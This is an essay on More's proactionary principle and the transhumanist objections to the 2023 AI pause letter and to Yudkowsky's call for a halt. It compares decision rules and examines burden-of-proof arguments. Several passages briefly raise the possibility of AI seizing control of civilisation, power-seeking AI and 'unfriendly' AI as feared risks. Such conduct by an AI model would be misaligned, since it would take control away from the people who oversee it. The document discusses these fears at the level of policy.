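# The proactionary principle and transhumanist objections to the 2023 AI pause letter

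## The 2023 pause letter and the transhumanists who opposed it

The proactionary principle is a rule for decisions about new technology that the philosopher Max More wrote based on an online summit in 2004. It presumes that people are free to innovate, puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict them, and treats the benefits lost to a restriction as a reason against it. Its older rival, the precautionary principle, is a family of rules that allow or require protective measures before science has established a harm. The two principles came into conflict over AI in the spring of 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training stronger models. Several prominent transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology,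 including ageing and death, opposed the letter.

The letter was mainly a reaction to large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from very large amounts of text. OpenAI had released the best known of them, GPT-4, that March. Developers make an LLM in a training run, the computation in which it learns from data before anyone uses it. Many of the companies developing LLMs said their goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Some people who feared AGI spoke of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

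### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Objections to state enforcement therefore apply to the moratorium, not to the voluntary pause requested first.

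The letter asked developers to pause only the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". The signatories wrote that they did not mean a pause on AI development in general, and wanted research to turn to making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to understand. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, added that companies could go on selling the systems already on the market, and that the request concerned a very small pool of developers. The letter gave no measure of "more powerful than GPT-4", so the FAQs suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy, with a threshold above which the pause would apply.

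The letter sets two standards for going ahead. Under the first, developers should not build powerful AI systems until "we are confident" that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, and the greater a system's potential effects, the more confidence is required. The letter rules out "unelected tech leaders" and assigns auditing to independent outside experts, but it doesn't specify who "we" are or name a body to decide when the standard has been met. The second standard applies to the safety protocols that laboratories and experts were to write during the pause. Systems that follow them should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the phrase criminal courts use for proof of guilt. A footnote cites as legal precedent the OECD's AI principles, under which systems must not pose "unreasonable safety risk". That test is much looser, because a laboratory could show that a risk was reasonable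 to run and still leave reasonable doubt about safety.

The standards also affect how long the pause would have lasted. Six months was the minimum, and if nobody could build a stronger system until people were confident about its effects, the pause could have continued indefinitely. The institute's staff conceded in the FAQ that the governance measures on their list would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The list covered new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, audits and certification, liability for harm that AI causes, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. The staff hoped the pause would help channel the political will for these measures, but did not say that training had to wait for all of them. Still, a critic who read the proposal as open-ended had some basis for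 doing so.

The signatories were optimistic about AI's benefits, writing that humanity could enjoy an "AI summer" in which it would reap the rewards of existing systems while society adapted. They treated the benefits lost by waiting as small, or at least worth giving up, and did not estimate them. They added that society had held back other technologies, and a footnote lists human cloning, changes to heritable human genes, gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics. That list would probably have reassured few extropians, since More's principle itself came out of a campaign against government restrictions on biotechnology.

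The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but reached the wider public a week later, when Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures. By 5 May there were 27,565, and the Future of Life Institute's page for the letter now shows 31,810. The signatories include Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, both of whom the institute's staff had consulted on the draft. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio explained his signature partly by citing the precautionary principle, which he said was being neglected as AI accelerated. One of the letter's most eminent signatories, as well as its later opponents, therefore saw the dispute in terms of the two principles.

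### Yudkowsky's call for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, explained in TIME on 29 March why he had not signed the letter. Nate Soares, then the institute's executive director, did sign. Yudkowsky thought a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that the signatories understated the danger and asked for too little. He expected that the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions would be the death of everyone on Earth. He estimated that learning to make such a system safe could easily take thirty years or more, and he thought there would be no second attempt if the first failed.

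Yudkowsky's proposed moratorium on large training runs was indefinite and worldwide, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the large computer clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. In notes added over the next two days, Yudkowsky denied having proposed a nuclear first strike and said he meant a conventional attack, which the members should carry out even if the target country threatened nuclear retaliation. He distinguished lawful force under a treaty from violence in the ordinary sense. He also wrote that he did not expect any state to adopt the plan.

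The letter and Yudkowsky's plan differ in duration, reach and enforcement, and the letter does not commit its signatories to airstrikes. Yet critics regularly treated the two together. Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, went from the letter to Yudkowsky's "rogue datacenter" within a few lines. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and the chair of Humanity+, asked whether the letter had shown an emergency that called for "bringing progress to a standstill", a phrase that describes Yudkowsky's plan better than the proposed pause. An argument that defeats a permanent ban backed by military force may not defeat a voluntary six-month pause, so each objection has to be checked against each proposal separately.

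No laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium, so nobody can point to the results of an actual pause, good or bad. Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, the physicist who had organised it, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the companies to stop, and blamed a "race to the bottom" between them. The institute has since moved somewhat closer to Yudkowsky's position. Its Statement on Superintelligence of September 2025, with 134,015 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support.

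### Two organisations and six critics

The people who objected on transhumanist grounds had mostly known one another for decades through two organisations. More and Tom Bell formed the older one, the Extropy Institute, in 1990, according to the institute's *Next Steps*. More coined "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy. The institute was officially neutral in politics, but Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes* describes many of its supporters as distinctly libertarian. It surely closed in 2006, although Humanity+'s *Changes at Humanity Plus and Our Future Path* gives 2004. The institute's closing notice is part of its 2006 strategic plan, and Vita-More, its president, announced the closure in May of that year in *Extropy Institute's Future*. The board said its next step was to make the proactionary principle known around the world.

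The second organisation is Humanity+. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded it in 1998 as the World Transhumanist Association. (Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of AI that surpasses people, is among the works that the pause letter cites in its first footnote.)

Six people with ties to one or both organisations appear in this debate on the side opposed to a halt:

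- Max More founded the Extropy Institute and wrote the proactionary principle.
- Natasha Vita-More was the Extropy Institute's president, and later chair and then executive director of Humanity+, a post she held until August 2024.
- Ben Goertzel runs SingularityNET, a project for decentralised AI, and helped to popularise the term AGI. An undated profile, TWIML's *Ben Goertzel*, lists him as chair of Humanity+.
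- Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, wrote one of the keynote statements for the Extropy Institute's 2004 summit, which survives as Kurzweil (2004), in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*.
- Ronald Bailey was another keynote participant. More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, lists ten of them, with Vita-More in the chair, and credits their statements and the discussion around them as a large part of the principle's basis.
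- Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur, sits on the AI Strategic Foresight Board of Humanity+, according to the Human+ AI Project, a programme on Vita-More's website.

Kurzweil and Bailey have only a weak connection to the organization. They took part in an online summit it held nineteen years earlier, but that does not make them its spokesmen.

Neither the Extropy Institute nor Humanity+ spoke for them. The Extropy Institute had closed almost seventeen years before the letter came out. Humanity+ seems never to have taken a formal position on it, and its members would have had trouble agreeing on one. In the candidate statements for its 2023 board election (Humanity+, 2023), Edward Hudgins, who later succeeded Vita-More as executive director, described his work as replacing "unfounded fears" about AI with a recognition of its benefits. Didier Coeurnelle, a Belgian longevity campaigner seeking a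 second term, wanted to combine that cause with reducing existential risks, above all those from AGI, which he called probably the most important question of the moment.

### The replies, and who named the principle

Four of the six answered within about three months:

- **26 April 2023.** Goertzel (2023), in *Don’t Shut Down AI Development*, quoted More's principle at length and by name. He suggested that the row over GPT-4 might begin a split between "proactionary and precautionary segments of society". He replied to the letter and to Yudkowsky in the same piece.
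- **5 May 2023.** Kurzweil published a short statement on why he had not signed. He made related points about lost benefits without mentioning the principle.
- **22 June 2023.** Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, written for the July issue of *Reason*, also took on both the letter and Yudkowsky. He defended learning by trial and error, again without naming the principle.
- **June 2023.** More published the essay "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". On 26 June, in a comment on a critic's blog, he tied its approach to the principle by name, as a way to find the most reasonable level of caution and the best institutions to apply it.

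Only Goertzel and More argued explicitly from the proactionary principle. Kurzweil and Bailey reached similar conclusions by similar reasoning, which is no accident since both had contributed to the summit behind the principle, but their arguments do not depend on it. Much of Goertzel's case also depends on a separate technical claim, that LLMs cannot become AGI, which anyone could accept or reject regardless of their views on burdens of proof.

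More said in that comment that his essay addressed the specific scenario of AI doom, and that most of the measures he listed related to it. Yudkowsky is therefore a more direct target than the Future of Life Institute, whose signatories also worried about propaganda and the loss of jobs.

Vita-More and Voss seem not to have published a reply to the letter in 2023. They took part in the dispute through an online debate on 9 January 2026, which Voss introduced and in which Vita-More and More argued against Yudkowsky. Vita-More's remarks there addressed Yudkowsky's forecast of extinction and can't easily be read as a judgment on a six-month pause.

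### Transhumanists on the other side

David Wood, the critic on whose blog More was commenting, was also a transhumanist. He co-founded Transhumanist UK and has been a director of Goertzel's SingularityNET, according to The Org's directory profile, *David Wood*. In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) shared More's hopes for advanced AI but disputed his estimate of the danger and his view of regulation. Wood asked for a course between stopping and rushing, which he called responsible development. More objected that he had never proposed to rush, but granted part of Wood's point about how to add up the risks.

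Yudkowsky was active on the Extropians mailing list in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as were the three people who joined him in the January 2026 debate: More, Vita-More and Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), which openly sides with the optimists, Yudkowsky was then enthusiastic about superintelligence but later changed his mind radically. Vita-More told the others "We're not aligned" after saying that they were all good people who had known each other for decades.

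Their shared history narrows the disagreement considerably. Unlike many of the letter's other critics, Yudkowsky does not think superhuman AI is impossible or far off, and Wood wants the same abundance as More. They disagree about how probable a catastrophe is, what would be lost in a delay, and which side has to prove its case before anyone acts.

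## What the proactionary principle says

The precautionary principle has no single agreed text, so how far More's alternative departs from it depends on which version is used for comparison. Its supporters all want regulators to stop waiting for proof of harm before they act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example. By the time scientists had established that it caused lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

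### Weak and strong precaution

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, is a standard example of a weak version of the precautionary principle. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They can still decline to act for other reasons, such as cost, and nobody is assigned the burden of proof.

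About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists drew up the much stronger Wingspread statement at a conference in 1998. The statement calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, even when science has not fully established cause and effect. It has no cost-effectiveness clause, and it puts the burden of proof on an activity's proponent "rather than the public".

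More drew similar distinctions in version 1.0 of the proactionary principle (2004). He asked whether the harm has to be serious or irreversible, whether the measures have to be cost-effective, and how much evidence of a causal link it takes to shift the burden of proof. He still judged all versions of the precautionary principle inadequate, and he quoted the Wingspread statement in a way that makes it look a little stronger than it is. He left out "fully" before "established" and stopped before two sentences that call for an open process including the affected parties and for examining every alternative, "including no action". By 2005 he had added nearly the same two requirements to his own principle.

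Philosophers have also tried to turn precaution into a formal rule of choice. The best-known candidate is maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose option A yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and option B yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects A, because 6 beats 5, even if B has only a 1 in 100 chance of yielding 5. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who defends the rule, therefore restricts it to cases that meet four conditions: nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the people deciding care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the feared outcomes are realistic. Transhumanists would rarely accept the condition about gains, since they care most about the gains.

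A different rule, minimax regret, does give weight to lost benefits. The regret of an option is the gap between its outcome and the best outcome any option would have produced in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate would do some harm (−5) but might prevent the lake's death (−12). The worst case is −17 with the treatment and −12 without it, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. The largest regret is 5 with the treatment and 7 without it, so minimax regret favours treating it. Each rule has defenders who regard it as the proper reading of precaution.

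### The summit of 2004 and its target

Transhumanists came to this debate late. At the Extropy Institute's conference in June 2001, Bailey asked the 150 or so participants whether they had heard of the precautionary principle, and fewer than ten raised their hands (*Live from Extro-5*, Reason, 2001). The institute held the online Vital Progress Summit from 15 to 29 February 2004, partly to respond to the principle.

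The summit's other target was the President's Council on Bioethics' *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by President George W. Bush's advisers on uses of biotechnology that go beyond treating disease. In the Extropy Institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004), the organisers promised a "ProActionary Statement" to counter both. They complained that the precautionary principle had become a rallying point for turning people against medicine that could cure disease. A first version of More's alternative was circulating by May. The report was less of a threat to research than this language suggests, because the council described its intent as educational rather than policy-oriented and had made its specific recommendations for legislation in an earlier report on cloning.

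The pause letter cites limits on human cloning and heritable genetic changes as good precedents. The summit's announcements contain neither support for nor opposition to these limits. The Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* contains only general complaints about opposition to biotechnology and the programmes of earlier conferences where speakers had promoted engineering the human germline, the genes that children inherit. Kurzweil argued in his keynote statement against giving up broad fields of research, but did not mention cloning or the germline.

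Some participants had taken a clear position elsewhere. In June 2003 Gregory Stock, a biotechnology scholar at UCLA and later one of the summit's thirteen keynote participants, debated the bioethicist George Annas, who had drafted a model treaty banning reproductive cloning and germline engineering worldwide. Stock opposed global bans and wanted countries to try different policies and learn from the results, though he thought cloning hardly mattered because so few people would want it. Bailey, another keynote participant, sided with Stock in *Making the Future Safe*, his account of the debate for Reason. Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, asked Annas what made him think that government was "good enough to not get us all killed". He seems at that time to have distrusted regulators as much as anyone there.

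Ten months after the summit, the board of Humanity+ resolved unanimously that treaties banning heritable genetic modification would violate human rights. *Transhumanist Position on Human Germline Genetic Modification* (Hughes, 2015) reprinted the resolution. The board accepted ordinary safety regulation for gene therapies but, citing the history of state eugenics, said governments should meet "a high burden of evidence" before interfering with parents' choices. At least two of the summit's keynote participants, and the board of a sister organisation, had therefore rejected restrictions that the letter treats as models.

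### More's six objections to precaution

Four of More's objections concern what precaution leaves out of the calculation:

- **Worst cases.** Users of the principle imagine a new technology at its worst, while assuming that doing without it will have no disastrous consequences.
- **Background risk.** They spend on hypothetical threats the money and attention that established ones need, such as infection and famine.
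- **The harm that restrictions do.** A country's health tends to rise with its standard of living, so a rule that slows economic activity can itself make people ill.
- **Benefits, and a bias towards nature.** They overlook what technology does for people. More cited the biochemist Bruce Ames, who had shown that almost all human exposure to dangerous chemicals is to natural ones, although the public mostly fears synthetic ones.

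More's remaining objections are about procedure. He thought it illegitimate to make innovators prove safety, especially when the name "precautionary" implies they are reckless before anyone has looked at the evidence. He also contrasted precaution with the common law, which holds people liable for the injuries they cause in proportion to the foreseeable risk. He wrote that a precautionary ban works like a preliminary injunction, except that no court has to grant it and nobody is held responsible for the harm it causes.

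These objections seriously weaken the strong version, most of all an "alternative formulation" that More gave without attribution. It would have society permit no new technology unless science could prove that no harm would result, a standard nothing could meet. The objections have much less force against the Rio version, whose cost-effectiveness clause already accounts for some of the costs of restriction. They also have less force against the European Union's practice. Holbrook and Briggle (2013) explain in *Knowing and acting* that the European Commission added requirements in 2000 for proportionality, consistency and an analysis of costs and benefits.

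The science policy scholar Stirling (2016) complains that critics of precaution often pay little attention to the form it actually takes, and the complaint largely fits More. A critic can reply that the precautionary principle has so many qualifications that it no longer forbids anything definite. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, treats this as one of the main unresolved problems for supporters, since opponents charge that the principle is either vacuous or irrational, depending on how it is interpreted.

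### Seven factors, then ten components

More's short statement of 2004 starts from the premise that people's freedom to innovate is "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". Anyone considering a restriction must therefore judge risks and opportunities by available science rather than popular perception, and count lost opportunities as well as the restriction's direct costs. They must also favour measures proportionate to the probability and size of the impact, and protect the freedom to experiment. Version 1.0 divides the principle into seven factors. The "almost-final" draft that More sent to the Extropy Institute's mailing list in November 2005 has ten components.

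| Version 1.0 (2004) | Draft of November 2005 |
|---|---|
| 1. Freedom to innovate; burden of proof on those who propose restrictions | 1. The same |
| 2. Available science, not popular perception; allowance for reasoning biases | 2. The same aim, plus published forecasting methods, disinterested experts, a devil's advocate and review panels |
| 3. Known and proven threats before hypothetical ones | 6. Now one of several priorities |
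| 4. Natural and technological risks on the same basis | 9. The same |
| 5. Estimates of lost opportunities and of the risks of substitutes | 3. The same, plus all reasonable alternatives, including no action |
| 6. Restrictions only for significant probability and severity, and in proportion | 7. The same |
| 7. Order of priority among threats | 6. The same order, with factor 3 added |
| No equivalent | 4. Openness to all affected parties |
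| No equivalent | 5. Methods no more complex than necessary |
| No equivalent | 8. Respect for people's different values and trade-offs |
| No equivalent | 10. A trigger for reviewing the decision |

Most of the additions concern how to reach a decision, and they make the principle look more like a procedure than a manifesto. The changes to the short statement matter more. In 2004 its duties applied only when somebody proposed a restriction. From More's version 1.2 of July 2005 onwards, they apply to anyone considering whether to "develop, deploy, or restrict" a technology, including developers. The instruction to "protect" people's freedom also became an instruction to give it "a high priority", so something else could outrank it. But the burden of proof stayed with those who want restrictions.

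More revised the principle again in *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)* (2008). He added that restrictions should be as narrow as they can be while still working, and that the review should come soon enough for "effective and affordable corrective action". He also dropped the priority that every earlier version had given to risks to human and other intelligent life over risks to other species.

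### Clauses for and against restriction

Component 7 of More's 2005 draft permits restrictions on an activity when its potential impact has "both significant probability and severity". If the activity also has benefits, decision makers must discount the harm according to how well society could adapt to it, and the restriction must be proportionate to the remaining harm. Component 6 gives irreversible or persistent harms priority over transient ones. Component 10 requires decision makers to revisit the question once conditions may have changed, so a temporary restriction should not become permanent through neglect.

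Other clauses make restriction harder, beginning with the burden of proof. Component 6 also gives known threats priority over hypothetical ones, immediate over distant, and more certain over less certain. A hypothetical, distant and uncertain danger therefore has lower priority on three criteria but higher priority on a fourth if it is irreversible, and More gave no rule for weighing these criteria against each other. When the economist Bryan Caplan praised the principle at Econlib (2007) for its appreciation of opportunity cost, a reader replied that these priorities could be dangerously misleading without the words "ceteris paribus" (other things being equal).

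Component 6 also contains two instructions that can conflict. It favours the measure with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. But decision makers are supposed to achieve this by putting more certain threats first, and expected value already takes certainty into account. Suppose one threat will certainly kill 10 people, and another has a 1 per cent chance of killing 10,000. The expected deaths are 10 and 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. If preventing either costs the same, acting on the uncertain threat has the higher expected value, even though the certain one is supposed to come first.

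Component 7 raises the same problem more sharply, because an impact must pass separate tests of probability and severity. A 1 per cent risk could fail the probability test no matter how many people it might kill. Max More put no number on "significant", so users of the principle can set the threshold low if they care about expected value or high if they dislike regulation.

### A drug with unknown side effects

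An invented case illustrates how the three approaches work. A new heart drug would prevent 500 deaths a year among the 100,000 people who need it. A few early patients have developed liver damage, and nobody knows whether the drug caused it. If it did, the drug would kill about 1 patient in 1,000 each year, or 100 people.

Under the Wingspread statement, a threat to health is enough to call for precautionary measures, and the manufacturer has to show that the drug is safe. A strict regulator would keep it off the market until then, and 500 people a year would die as a result. The regulator would have to consider those deaths when examining alternatives, as the statement requires, but the statement contains no instructions for weighing them.

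The Rio Declaration is about the environment, but its reasoning also applies to medicine. Fatal liver damage is serious and irreversible, so the regulator may not delay action just because the causal link is uncertain. The action must still be cost-effective. Regular blood tests and a warning to doctors probably qualify, but a ban that causes 500 deaths to prevent at most 100 does not.

Under the proactionary principle, the regulator must justify any restriction. If pharmacologists put the chance of a causal link at 20 per cent, the expected deaths from the drug are 0.2 × 100 = 20 a year, against 500 from withholding it. The regulator would approve the drug, let informed patients decide whether to take it, and set a date to review the evidence. Blood tests would be a proportionate safeguard if they let doctors stop treatment in time. Weak precaution would lead to almost the same decision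 in practice. The principle does not always favour approval. If the drug treated hay fever and saved no lives, 20 expected deaths a year would probably justify keeping it off the market.

Weak precaution and the proactionary principle lead to different results when nobody can estimate the probability of harm. Suppose the damage feared from a drug would take fifteen years to appear, and no one can say how likely it is. Weak precaution still applies, because it is meant for this kind of uncertainty. A regulator following More's principle would struggle to show "significant probability", and patients might take the drug for fifteen years before evidence of harm appeared.

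### Sunstein, Fuller, and Holbrook and Briggle

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also used drug approval to argue that precaution defeats itself. Strict testing protects patients from badly tested drugs but deprives other patients of new medicines, so approving a drug and delaying it both create risks. In a 2008 article that Holbrook and Briggle quote, Sunstein concluded that the precautionary principle "bans what it simultaneously requires". This goes further than More's complaint that restrictions do harm, since it implies that precaution, taken literally, forbids every option. But the argument does not support More's own burden of proof. If both options carry risks, the natural conclusion is to compare those risks without a presumption in favour of either option.

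The sociologist Steve Fuller adopted More's principle but gave it very different politics, which he and Veronika Lipinska developed in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). More mainly wants to protect innovators from restriction. According to Holbrook and Briggle's summary of his 2012 articles, Fuller wants a welfare state that rewards citizens for taking risks and protects them when the risks go badly. He would put the state in charge of risk-taking partly to keep control of it from corporations that care mostly about profit. Remedios and Dusek (2018), in *Proactionary and precautionary principles and welfare state 2.0*, describe risk-taking as the core of the proactionary principle, and Fuller puts more weight on it than More does. Fuller describes proactionary policymakers as seeking the best available opportunities, a strategy that decision theorists call maximax. More's text, with its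 proportionality and expected values, does not go that far.

Holbrook and Briggle doubt that the proactionary and precautionary principles are opposites. They place both on a single scale of how much people should know before acting, with a "cartoon version" of one principle at each end. Max More would not release a chemical that nobody knew anything about, and defenders of precaution do not want to end industry. Holbrook and Briggle think More could present the principles as polar opposites only by describing precaution in extreme terms. His misquotation of the Wingspread statement supports their view, as does the heart drug example, at least when someone can estimate the odds.

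Holbrook and Briggle also describe a cynical reading, that people choose whichever principle supports a conclusion they have already reached. For example, the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is precautionary about fracking (breaking up rock with high-pressure fluid to release oil and gas) but proactionary about solar and wind power. Holbrook and Briggle propose discussing a "burden of risk" instead of the burden of proof: who should pay to reduce the uncertainty, who should bear which possible harms, and who should repair the damage. That agenda is sensible for fracking, because people harmed by it could be compensated, but nobody could be compensated after human extinction.

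Extinction is almost absent from this literature. Holbrook and Briggle do not discuss it. Fuller's ideal risk-taker, the "moral entrepreneur", turns a crisis into a chance to learn something new, which presupposes that people survive it. Sunstein came closest to discussing extinction in *Laws of Fear* (2005), where he kept a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. More's versions from 2004 to 2008 never mention extinction, and the closest they come is giving priority to irreversible harms.

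The omission is surprising, because extinction had come up at his own summit. In his keynote statement, Kurzweil warned that self-replicating nanobots (microscopic robots) could endanger everything physical, living or not, and he called "unfriendly" AI "the most daunting challenge of all". He wanted to develop defences faster than the dangers grew, because he thought a ban would only drive the research underground.

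## The burden of proof: how strong the case for a pause must be

Goertzel built his reply to the letter around More's burden of proof. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who wants to pause the development of a technology needs a strong justification, which means showing a danger that is clear, immediate and very serious.
2. The signatories of the letter did not show such a danger from models more powerful than GPT-4.
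3. The pause is therefore unjustified.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so supporters of the letter have to reject one of them. They could say that a six-month pause needs less justification than Goertzel demanded, or that the danger was already clear enough.

More's text gives some support to requiring a weaker case for a pause. It requires a significant probability and severity of harm before restrictions, and uses immediacy only to help decision makers choose between measures. Goertzel made immediacy a condition, since he objected to pausing any technology with mixed effects and "no immediate huge deadly threat". He also quoted More's short 2004 statement. More's July 2005 revision would have required OpenAI, too, to assess the risks of GPT-5 through an objective, open process before developing it.

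Goertzel quoted one paragraph of the letter as evidence that it showed no clear danger. In that paragraph, the signatories ask whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate all jobs, replace humanity or take control of civilisation. He called this "weak tea" as grounds for an emergency stop, and not so different from complaints about the internet or mobile phones. The comparison is fair for propaganda and jobs, but few people feared that mobile phones would take control of civilisation. Goertzel also ignored the letter's first footnote, where the Future of Life Institute lists twelve works on AI risk, including Joseph Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. But citing these works does not demonstrate a clear danger, and the signatories put no probability on any of the four outcomes.

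### Speech, printers and viruses

Goertzel compared the freedom to develop AI with freedom of speech. He wrote that most Americans accept a ban on shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre but do not ban speech just because it might lead someone to act illegally or immorally. The comparison fits a government moratorium better than a voluntary pause. People protect speech partly because governments abuse the power to silence critics, and a government could also abuse the power to forbid training runs. A laboratory that agrees with its competitors to wait six months silences nobody. Harmful speech also usually leaves time for a reply, while the signatories feared systems that people could no longer control.

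Goertzel's comparison with 3D printers distinguishes a machine's purpose from its possible uses. The proactionary principle would allow a ban on a printer designed to make cheap bombs from kitchen ingredients, but not on general-purpose printers, even though some can print guns. This is a good argument against banning GPT-4, which the letter did not propose. It is weaker for models that nobody has trained yet. An engineer knows roughly what a printer will be able to make before building it, whereas developers discover much of what a large model can do by training and then testing it. Goertzel granted that LLMs had some interesting emergent abilities, though he thought AGI would need quite different ones.

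He would also have accepted a ban on an LLM that "demonstrably" turned everyone who talked to it into a murderous psychopath. But nobody could demonstrate this until people had talked to the model, so the ban would come after some of the harm. That may be tolerable if the harm stays small and people can withdraw the product.

Goertzel's examples of things that people should ban or slow down are bioweapons, suitcase nuclear bombs and mutated killer viruses. Bombs and bioweapons are easy cases because they are made to kill, but viruses are a harder case for him because some virologists make pathogens more dangerous in order to prepare for epidemics. The case for restricting that work depends on what could go wrong, regardless of the researchers' intentions, so a technology can have real benefits and still be a proper target for restrictions. The comparison also helps Goertzel, because the danger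 of viruses was well established. They had killed millions of people before anyone altered one in a laboratory, whereas in 2023 the case for an AI catastrophe was still mostly theoretical.

Goertzel also discussed an experiment in which chemists used an AI system for finding medicines to search for chemical weapons, and got 40,000 candidates in six hours. He said the system was ChatGPT, but the Future of Life Institute's FAQ, apparently describing the same work, mentions a model meant to generate drugs. Goertzel was not worried, because he thought terrorists lack materials more than information. He also argued that the candidates were variations on a known agent, so any company hired to make one would recognise it and refuse. He added that an AGI capable of creative leaps could no doubt invent horrifying new agents, so much of his reassurance depends on LLMs being unable to make such leaps.

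### The same evidence, opposite verdicts

Goertzel concluded that developers should carry on, while the institute's staff concluded that they should wait, even though both described the state of knowledge in nearly the same way. Goertzel wrote that the precise capabilities and limitations of LLMs were "not yet solidly known". The staff wrote that AI systems were growing ever more powerful and that "we don't know their upper bound".

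A burden of proof determines what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, so people who assign it differently can disagree without disputing any fact. Suppose both sides think the chance that the next model causes a disaster is between 0.1 and 5 per cent, and nobody can narrow the range. One side requires proof of safety, meaning a chance below 0.5 per cent, and the other requires proof of danger, meaning a chance above 2 per cent. The evidence establishes neither, so the first side would stop training and the second would let it continue. These figures are invented, as neither Goertzel nor the signatories gave any. If new research narrowed the range to between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent, both sides would let training continue, and if it showed a range of 3 to 5 per cent, both would stop it.

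Before a training run, whichever side has the burden of proof will probably fail to meet it. Nobody can test a model that does not exist, so critics cannot show that it is dangerous, and developers cannot show beyond a reasonable doubt that it is safe. The outcome then depends almost entirely on who has to prove their case.

A decent argument for putting at least part of the burden of proof on developers is that they have most of the evidence. They know what the training data contains and can test the model before anyone else sees it. OpenAI had already accepted a version of this. The signatories quoted its statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied that this point had come. They and OpenAI disagreed mainly about timing, at least on independent review.

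The argument for More's position is that proving a general-purpose tool safe is harder than proving it harmful. A developer has to rule out every serious harm, including harms nobody has thought of, while a critic only has to establish one. An interviewee in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two* proposed a compromise in which the proactionary principle is the general rule and precaution is a side constraint. But anyone who wanted to enforce precaution in a specific case would still have the burden of proof, so this would not have helped the signatories much.

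### What LLMs supposedly could not do

Goertzel also argued that stronger LLMs would not be very dangerous. In his account, an LLM answers a request by finding similar requests and actions in its memory of the web and combining them. The model seems to have general intelligence because the web covers so much of human activity, but it cannot make big leaps beyond its training data. He said LLMs were strongly limited in inventive creativity, in dealing with highly novel situations, and in sustaining chains of careful original reasoning. Without these abilities and some form of agency, he thought, LLMs were about as threatening as Reddit or TikTok. He considered it almost certain that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would still be unable to make sizable creative leaps. He thought LLMs might be useful parts of an AGI, but that nobody could upgrade an LLM into one.

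Goertzel argued that a society of LLMs, if anyone could build one, would only produce modest variations on things people had already done, and that an LLM trained on music up to 1900 would never invent jazz. He also borrowed a challenge from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which is to train an LLM only on text from before some year and show that it can discover one scientific principle that people discovered later. Marcus signed the pause letter, so someone can have a low opinion of LLMs without accepting Goertzel's verdict.

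The claim about sustained reasoning has failed. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined them a few days later. One of the papers, 199 pages long, proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrow sliver of that region. The proof also exists in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The statement of the theorem in Lean is only nine lines long, so there is little risk of having proved the wrong thing by accident.

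The model failed far more often than it succeeded. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, or roughly 9 per cent. The model fully solved 63 per cent of those and proved special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI also withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen. The low success rate matters to anyone relying on the system. But Goertzel had expected long reasoning chains to remain intractable without fundamental changes to the architecture, and if the architecture is still the same, a few sound proofs are enough to refute that.

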